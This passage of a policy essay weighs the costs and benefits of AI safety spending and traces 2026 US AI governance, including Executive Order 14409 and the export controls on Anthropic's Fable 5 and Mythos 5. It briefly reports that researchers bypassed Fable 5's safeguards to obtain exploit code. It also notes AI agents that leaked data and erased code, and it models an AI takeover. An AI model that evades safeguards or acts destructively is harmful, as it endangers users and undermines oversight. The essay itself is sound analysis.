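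Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as killing at least five people in nine, so this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They use a low official value of $7 million per life, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. With the current official value of $14.2 million per life and no other changes, the discounted benefit would be about $1.3 trillion.

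These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. If they also use a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive, so the case doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

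The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is plausible, but it rests on judgment rather than measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if the reduction is less than about 0.06 points.

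The case is firmer for pandemics, because the historical record allows a calculation that nobody can do for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures are projected to cost.

AI also accounts for a small part of the package, at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. The required reduction is small, but the money is for research, and Shulman and Thornley's package doesn't limit AI development. Its price therefore leaves out the cost that opponents of AI regulation worry about most.

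Jones asks how much a country should spend on AI risk alone, assuming that it will develop AI anyway. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then either die in a catastrophe or live on. His baseline has four main assumptions:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Spending can remove half of that risk at most.
- A full year's GDP spent on safety would remove half of the removable part.
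- A life is worth $10 million.

The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

His answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The best spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. It falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the value for each assumption at random from a range. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective.

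These percentages look too high even using Jones's own value of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In return, each person's risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure the value of life in years of income but count ten years of spending as one.

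If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best policy is to spend nothing. If the initial risk is 5%, the same formula with consistent units gives an optimal spending level of about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So his conclusion may well be right, but only if the risk is several times larger than his baseline or spending reduces it more effectively than he assumes.

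How much the spending would reduce risk is probably the most important unknown. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, that sum would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction at least twenty times as large. Part of the difference is that their package includes measures such as vaccines, which people already know how to make. It's also reasonable to expect the first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem to do more than Jones's smooth curve implies. But nobody has good evidence on how much risk a dollar of AI safety research removes.

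### What delay would cost

The estimates so far treat safety as something a government buys. Slowing AI down has a different kind of cost, because people give up whatever AI would have done for them in the meantime. Suppose a one-year delay cuts 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a disaster that would kill every American, a reduction worth $4.7 trillion. If AI would have made the country 1% richer during that year, the delay costs about $280 billion, far less than the benefit. If AI would have made the country 20% richer, the delay costs about $5.6 trillion, more than the benefit, though the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.2 points.

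AI might also save lives. About three million Americans die each year, so if AI-designed medicines would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 300,000 more deaths, almost as many as the 330,000 it would prevent on average. The comparison isn't exact, because the people saved by new medicines would tend to be older and have fewer years left. Still, Jones reports a similar finding from his earlier work, that relatively large risks from AI can be worth taking if it reduces mortality.

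Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same choice over a much longer period. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Growiec and Prettner compare a future in which humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. If the AI's goals match human welfare, consumption grows by around 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. They then ask what risk of extinction an impartial planner would accept for the chance of faster growth.

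If future welfare is discounted at 3% a year and risk aversion is set at a level the paper describes as realistic, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28% (misprinted in one passage as 0.0028%). This risk applies at the moment AI takes over, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

The result depends heavily on risk aversion, which in their model determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure the value of consuming C times the minimum needed for survival as

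u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the degree of risk aversion. When θ is 1.5, consuming 100 times the minimum has a value of 1.8, and consuming 10,000 times the minimum has a value of 1.98. No amount of wealth can push it above 2, so even spectacular growth adds little, while extinction loses everything. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, which has no upper limit, and the same increase in consumption doubles the value. The tolerable risk is then about 45%. When θ is 2, it is about 0.001%.

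The tolerable risk of 0.28% also depends on how far people already are from bare survival. The published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on $1. On that assumption, life is already almost as good as it can get, so AI can add little. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, the formula would put the tolerable risk at about 6%. Growiec and Prettner are right that a cautious planner would demand a much safer AI than an adventurous planner would, but the 0.28% figure is too sensitive to its assumptions to serve as a safety standard.

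They also estimate how much people should be willing to pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. They find it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1% risk of extinction at takeover and a further 1% risk fifty years later. They used a risk aversion of 1, which they say gives a lower bound.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, since current spending is close to zero as a share of global GDP. But their 10% figure is the price of a guarantee that removes the risk completely, and no such guarantee is available. Someone who would pay $1,000 for a cure should not necessarily give $1,000 to a researcher who might find it. The figure estimates the value of success, but a government would still have to ask how much its spending would reduce the risk.

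### Protection before economic interest

Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of AI risk from well-known figures in the field, and these range from below 0.01% to above 95%. Depending on which estimate is used, a calculation can justify almost any policy. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore prefer a rule that doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk.

The best-known rule of this kind is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle already obliges states to regulate AI. Its authors, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, consider it a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states must act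 against the risk of extinction even though nobody knows how large it is. They accept that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

A European court went further in 2002, when Artegodan and other drug companies challenged a European Commission order that countries withdraw certain appetite suppressants from sale. The court described the precautionary principle as a general principle of European Community law. Under that principle, it said, authorities must prevent specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and must put the protection of those interests ahead of economic interests.

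But the drug companies won. The court held that the Commission had no power to make the order, and that in any case an authority needed new scientific evidence to withdraw a medicine it had already approved. So even a court that ranked health above money expected the authorities to show that the risk was real. The judgment concerned medicines in Europe and doesn't bind any government's policy on AI.

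The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more basic objection to broad versions of the principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that they give no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. Banning a drug protects patients from its side effects but may leave their disease untreated, so a regulator who must avoid every serious risk can neither approve the drug nor ban it.

Sunstein proposes a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. In such cases, he thinks, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. By that rule, a government should require safeguards on AI, because the worst outcome might be some lost growth with them and a catastrophe without them. Sunstein adds that the government should still consider what the precautions cost and whether they create catastrophic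 risks of their own.

That last condition matters a great deal for AI. If restraint might let a hostile rival gain decisive power, both options have a catastrophic worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Applying the rule also requires a way to decide which catastrophes deserve attention. Fearon's complaint about AI that can do anything physics permits applies here, since anyone can imagine a disaster terrible enough to justify any precaution. To exclude far-fetched disasters, a government has to judge which are more likely, so it can't set probability aside.

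In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue that governments should put security spending through the same tests as other spending that saves lives, which many governments don't do. They estimate that after 2001 the United States spent about $75 billion more a year on homeland security. They calculate that, to be justified, the extra spending would have had to prevent 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in New York's Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. They think officials focused on the worst case and neglected its probability.

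Their method is useful because it doesn't require an agreed probability of attack. It calculates how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost, and people can then judge whether that is believable. A $10-billion-a-year programme to monitor AI systems would have to prevent ten incidents a year if each one did $1 billion of damage. If it were meant to prevent a disaster that would kill every American, it would have to lower the yearly risk by only about one in 470,000.

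Mueller and Stewart's findings about terrorism apply less easily to AI. Terrorists have attacked often enough for researchers to estimate how frequent and destructive attacks usually are, and a country can recover from nearly all of them. Mueller and Stewart want governments to be neutral about risk, which means treating a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion like a certain loss of $1 billion. That is sensible for losses that average out over many years and programmes, but extinction or permanent domination by another state would not average out.

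This gives a government good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid the gravest disasters, as people do when they insure their homes. But a government can still pay too much. Mueller and Stewart therefore have the better argument that costs should be counted, though defenders of precaution have a good argument about how to weigh them. Ignoring costs altogether would need a further justification, which neither the Artegodan judgment nor Sunstein's principle provides.

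### When safety makes a country richer

Jackson argues that safety can be a source of profit for a country as well as a cost of avoiding disaster. He thinks the benefits of advanced AI will arrive over many years, whereas many AI strategies assume that the first country to develop it will win a prize. He also thinks accidents, misuse and disruption will reduce those benefits, so a country's wealth will depend on what remains after it has paid for the damage.

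Jackson expects a lot of damage. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. Jackson thinks AI agents will make these interactions more complicated and leave even less time for correction. He cites reports of agents that leaked sensitive information and erased companies' code, and a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

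Jackson describes four possible futures, ranging from one where occasional small incidents barely affect the benefits of AI to one where the damage greatly exceeds those benefits. For the two in the middle, where benefits and costs are nearly equal, he compares the country that develops advanced AI first with a runner-up whose costs from incidents are 5% lower. In both cases the runner-up eventually does better.

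Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and incidents that cost 90, so that it keeps 10. A rival that gets the same benefits but suffers 5% less damage loses 85.5 and keeps 14.5, which is 45% more. Even if the rival starts three years later, its total gains overtake the leader's in less than ten years.

The result depends on the assumption that incidents consume most of the benefits. If they cost the leader only 10 a year, the leader keeps 90 and the rival 90.5, and the rival needs more than 500 years to catch up. Jackson says the 5% is notional, and he has no data on how large the costs will be. Most of the incidents he lists were fairly small. He thinks the best case is probably a future with occasional small incidents. In that future, safety still brings a net benefit but is unlikely to decide which country ends up ahead.

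His argument also covers a limited range of measures and harms. It deals mainly with resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from incidents. He recommends steps such as limiting what agents can access, keeping systems that work without AI, and preparing emergency services for AI failures. He deliberately sets aside extinction and similar catastrophes, though he doesn't suggest that governments should ignore them.

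His argument therefore complements the national-security one well, since the latter is strongest for harms that money can't repair. A finance ministry that cared only about growth would have reason to fund defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and runaway agents without being persuaded that security outranks wealth. It would have less reason to fund protection against a disaster it thought would probably never happen.

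### Which claims need costs set aside

The claim that governments should do more for AI safety than companies would do on their own still holds when all costs are counted. Companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster because much of the harm would fall on others and limited liability caps their owners' losses. Government action is therefore justified for any measure that reduces the risk enough to be worth its cost. Research, testing and monitoring that cost a few billion dollars would need to reduce the risk by only a tiny amount if the disaster could kill much of the population. Anyone who considers these measures a waste of money would have to argue that the measures do almost nothing or that the risk is close to zero.

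A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify by weighing costs against benefits. Whether it is justified depends on the probability of disaster, how much a halt would lower it, what AI would have contributed in the meantime, and how averse to risk a society should be. If the risk were 5% and a halt would remove most of it, the halt could easily be justified. If the risk were 0.01%, it probably could not be, unless the benefits of AI turned out to be small. Supporting a halt whatever these numbers are does require setting costs aside, as does accepting any economic cost for any reduction in risk.

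Shulman and Thornley point out that such a policy would also struggle in a democracy. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to preventing extinction for the sake of future generations would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps deny people technologies that could lengthen their lives, and they expect that it would soon lose the support of most voters. It may therefore be voted out before its policy can improve security.

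Cost-benefit analysis is less useful for assessing the threat from a rival state. Economists can estimate what a war would cost, but not what it's worth to a country to make its own decisions. Politicians have to judge that, and they can reasonably set the value very high. Their judgment doesn't affect the independence reading, which holds even if safety is free.

Even a government that put security first would have to choose between measures, because money spent on one is not available for another. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller compared two American responses to the hijackings of 2001. Stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they were expected to save, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. Both were meant to prevent another hijacking, and someone willing to pay any price for that would have had even more reason to buy the doors first.

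## How governments set security apart from economic review

Before American officials issue a major regulation, they normally have to compare its costs and benefits, as Stewart and Mueller did for cockpit doors. The law exempts military and foreign affairs regulations from some of this work. World trade law and European law also have security exemptions, with different effects. In June 2026 the US government used its export powers to stop foreigners from using two AI models, and its letter to the company didn't explain the danger.

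### The American exemptions

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to compare costs and benefits. They must send significant rules to a White House office and may go ahead only if they judge that the benefits justify the costs. Trump kept this system and extended it to agencies historically independent of the president, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). The system was still running in November 2026, when a government list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had new entries from two of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission.

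Clinton's order exempts rules that concern a "military or foreign affairs function", except those on procurement or on the import or export of "non-defense articles and services". An agency can therefore skip the cost-benefit comparison for a rule on selling missiles to an ally, but not for one on selling commercial software abroad. The best AI models are commercial products that armies also want, so officials could disagree about whether rules on exporting them are exempt.

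In January 2025, Trump issued another order with a wider exemption. It requires agencies to name at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one, but exempts rules on military, national-security, homeland-security, foreign-affairs and immigration matters. An agency that wanted to regulate AI safety would have a strong incentive to describe its rules as national-security rules.

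US agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments, and people harmed by the final version can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Congress has separately exempted the Commerce Department's export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons, from nearly all of this. The exemption is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) and was still in force in March 2026. An earlier export law contained the same exemption long before the worry about AI, and ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, noted that it made licensing decisions final and unreviewable.

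A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but such a case is hard to win. Esquel, a Hong Kong clothing maker, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers by restricting exports to one of its subsidiaries over alleged forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block the restriction because only an extreme error by the agency would have justified doing so.

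In 2025 the State Department tried to broaden the Administrative Procedure Act's general exemption for foreign affairs by declaring that every agency's efforts to control international trade were a foreign-affairs function. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that courts would ultimately decide whether the declaration was valid (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025).

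A general rule on exports of commercial AI models would therefore skip public comment and most court review, but the White House would still compare its costs and benefits. A letter to one company can avoid that comparison too, because Clinton's order covers only rules that apply generally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

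### Trade treaties and the European exclusion

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, has contained a security exception since 1947. Under Article XXI, a country may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" leave nothing for a tribunal to decide. But the article limits such actions to those that relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or that are taken during "war or other emergency in international relations".

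A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rejected the American reading in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods crossing Russia on their way to Central Asia. The panel held that it could judge for itself whether an emergency existed and whether the limits could plausibly protect the interest Russia claimed. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. But the panel described essential security interests fairly narrowly, as those tied to core functions of the state such as protecting its territory and people from external threats. It also warned governments not to relabel ordinary trade interests as security.

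The United States lost a similar case in 2022 over tariffs on steel and aluminium that Trump had imposed on national-security grounds. The WTO panels did not accept that a worldwide glut of metal was an emergency in international relations. The US government rejected the rulings and appealed to a WTO body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings cannot take effect while the appeal is unheard. Tribunals can therefore distinguish security from protectionism in principle, but a determined government can ignore their rulings.

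Using an AI model over the internet is probably a service rather than a good, but the WTO's treaty on services has nearly the same security exception as its treaty on goods. A government that feared a rival army's use of AI could invoke the exception by pointing to an emergency between states, but it would have more trouble doing so if it feared that one of its own companies would lose control of an AI system.

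The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. This follows from the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. The Act applies if someone later uses a military system for civilian work. In a 2020 case on the mass retention of phone and internet records, the EU's highest court held that a state can't escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security.

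The European exclusion frees armies and intelligence services, the users with the most dangerous purposes, from safety rules. Calling something a security matter can therefore lead to less safety regulation, which is the opposite of what the national-security argument supports. Governments have an understandable reason for the exclusion, since few of them want an outside regulator inspecting their weapons.

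### How the order of 2 June took shape

Until 2026, the US government tested frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department. It worked under publicly announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

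Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do made the matter more urgent. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them. Officials drafted an order that would let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before release, reportedly for 90 days.

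Trump was due to sign an order in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives watching. He called off the event a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". According to Tillipman, phone calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly derailed the signing.

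On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set the period of government access for testing at 30 days, down from 90. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes this as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation. How much the shorter period weakens security depends on how long a proper test takes.

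The 30 days also end when the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long such partners can have a model to themselves.

The order also gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to decide which models count as covered, leaving CAISI's parent agency with only an advisory role. A week later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

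The White House's promise not to create mandatory licensing states only that "nothing in this section" of the order authorises a licensing requirement, so it does not affect powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.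 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is correct, the letter took a product away from a very large number of people and left potential attackers with several substitutes.

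The government has defended the decision only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that it was "based on our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that "is-informed" letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No other department therefore had to assess whether the measure was worth its cost.

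The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, although the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

It is less clear whether a foreigner who uses an AI model has received an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is an export only if the technology is "released" to them. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

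The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing. The rules on releases inside the United States do not cover software in the form a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the controls. Showing that the letter was unreasonable would probably not be enough to win, because of the exemption for export controls.

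Economic considerations came back in the negotiations that followed. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

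The government addressed the harm first and the cost afterwards, largely in line with the priority reading. The initial decision was the weak point, because nobody outside the government could check whether the harm was grave enough to justify skipping the usual review.

### From GPT-5.6 to the December bills

At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, reports that OpenAI didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

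Think tanks with very different politics described the result in similar words. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise".

Companies can still legally refuse to take part, but their choice isn't completely free. Kessler, the official who controls their exports, told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the path in Trump's order.

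Tillipman writes that the government can also put pressure on companies because it is a very large customer. It can give bidders credit for taking part in the tests and later make participation a condition of sale. Something like this happened with FedRAMP, a federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical requirement for companies that wanted to sell to them, and Congress later wrote it into law. In this way, the government could use companies' commercial interests to enforce a security policy.

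Officials finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those people can use only through the developer) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.

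That exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders could argue, perhaps correctly, that covering American open models would mainly handicap American developers because the framework wouldn't restrain Chinese ones, but this is largely an argument about competition. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both open and closed models and whose chief executive favours open ones, had staff at the meetings.

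In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. The July attack on Hugging Face was such an incident.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of protection the companies promised: internal controls on models during training and use, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the other three. Trump called this "self-policing". The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

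The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals and may get in the way. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged plan to slow, or "pace", AI development together. A court could treat an agreement to be careful as an agreement not to compete. If the government wants companies to hold back together, it may have to order them to do so or give them legal protection.

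By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for a more formal system, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the licensing that Trump's order disclaims.
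- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

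### Names and budgets

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

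Britain replaced the word "safety" in its AI institute's name with "security", and the United States replaced it with "standards and innovation". Both institutes kept testing models for many of the same dangers, especially help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the new names are weak evidence of what either government was doing, even though they suggest opposite priorities.

Budgets are somewhat better evidence. The British institute has had about £66 million a year, while Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American one in 2024. Relative to GDP, Britain was spending roughly sixty times as much. Shulman and Thornley's package, by comparison, allows up to $1 billion a year for AI.

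These figures leave out a good deal of American spending. The National Security Agency, which now decides which models are covered, has a secret budget. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, an increase about 18 times as large as what Congress set aside for the institute in 2024. The request suggests that the administration would rather pay to restrict technology than to study it, although export controls cover far more than AI.

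A larger budget also doesn't guarantee more action. When Kessler's bureau made that request, it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

### Has the US government securitised AI?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, allowing governments to justify measures outside ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). In their account, someone with authority first declares that something valuable, such as a country, faces a threat to its existence. They call this declaration a "securitising move". The issue is securitised only if the relevant audience believes the claim, and that audience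 will then tolerate steps it would normally resist, such as secrecy or rule by decree.

In securitisation theory, a government can securitise an imaginary danger or fail to securitise a real one, so evidence that officials had securitised AI would not show that they had exaggerated the risk. Still, Wæver thought it was usually better to keep an issue in ordinary politics, where people can argue about it and change their minds.

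By this standard, Executive Order 14409 was at most a partial success for those who saw AI as a security threat. They persuaded the president to act, but the two factions in his administration kept bargaining as they would over any other policy, and he ended up with a shorter review that companies could decline. Making the review optional suggests that the government had not fully accepted AI as a threat to survival.

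The letter of 12 June looks more like securitisation, because the government acted suddenly, in secret and without the usual checks. But it lacks one element of securitisation, an audience, because officials didn't make a public case before they acted. They didn't need to, since Congress had exempted export controls from normal procedure long before.

Buzan and colleagues argue that when a type of threat keeps returning, a state can institutionalise securitisation by setting up permanent arrangements for it, as most states have done with their armed forces. Officials then no longer have to prove that each case is urgent. An exemption that Congress had kept since the Cold War seems to have worked this way in June, when it gave officials an emergency power over a chatbot before the country had agreed that AI was an emergency.

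Other scholars, such as Didier Bigo, focus less on speeches than on the routine work of security agencies. To them, the transfer of decisions from CAISI to the National Security Agency might matter more than anything Trump said. People can challenge results published by a civilian office much more easily than those of a secret test.

### Secrecy, discretion and the case for speed

Tillipman accepts that some secrecy is necessary, because developers could prepare a model for a test if they knew the questions. She objects that the standard is also secret. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model will count as covered, and the order gives it no right to appeal. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a more practical worry, that companies outside the August meetings may not volunteer for reviews they know too little about. If so, secrecy would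 weaken the programme by reducing participation.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a security decision from a political one. In February 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a court later temporarily blocked. Some observers therefore wondered whether the June letter was a punishment, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that people couldn't easily tell. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly give only one political party early access. None of this proves that the government acted in bad faith in June, but even an official with sound reasons would have benefited from a process that let others confirm them.

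The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" makes a broader criticism. The phrase builds on the work of political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states gain power by controlling access to the key points of a network. A chokepoint state also controls such points at home, and uses them to reward allies and punish opponents. On this view, Trump's order suits the largest AI companies because they help design the framework and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors have to guess at the rules.

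The June controls don't fit this account very well, since they hit one of the largest companies hardest. But a large company can afford to double the number of people working on a model's safeguards, as Anthropic did before it launched Fable 5, while a small one might not survive 18 days without its main product.

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie criticise the thresholds that governments use to decide which AI models are dangerous. They object to the belief that danger grows with the computing power used to train a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. With specialised data and ordinary hardware, an adversary could build a harmful system for one task that falls well below any such threshold. They also argue that governments have no settled definition of what it means to turn AI into a weapon. Without one, officials can easily move the thresholds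 when industrial priorities change, and security policy becomes a contest over competitiveness.

The test in Executive Order 14409 meets part of this objection because it measures what a model can do, not how much computing power went into it. But outsiders can't see a classified threshold, so they wouldn't notice if officials moved it to help a favoured company. Under the August framework, if officials read "state-of-the-art" literally, a model would stop being covered once better ones appeared, even though it was as dangerous as before. Reddie similarly argued in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that, with the June controls, the government was stretching export rules to cover a technology they don't fit.

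The main argument for these powers is that AI threats move faster than ordinary rulemaking. A new regulation often takes a year or more, while criminals could exploit a flaw in a model's safeguards the day they learn of it. A detailed public explanation might also teach them how to exploit it. Transformer reported that an official told Axios in June that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could happen within weeks. A regulation that took a year would have come too late to impose that lockdown.

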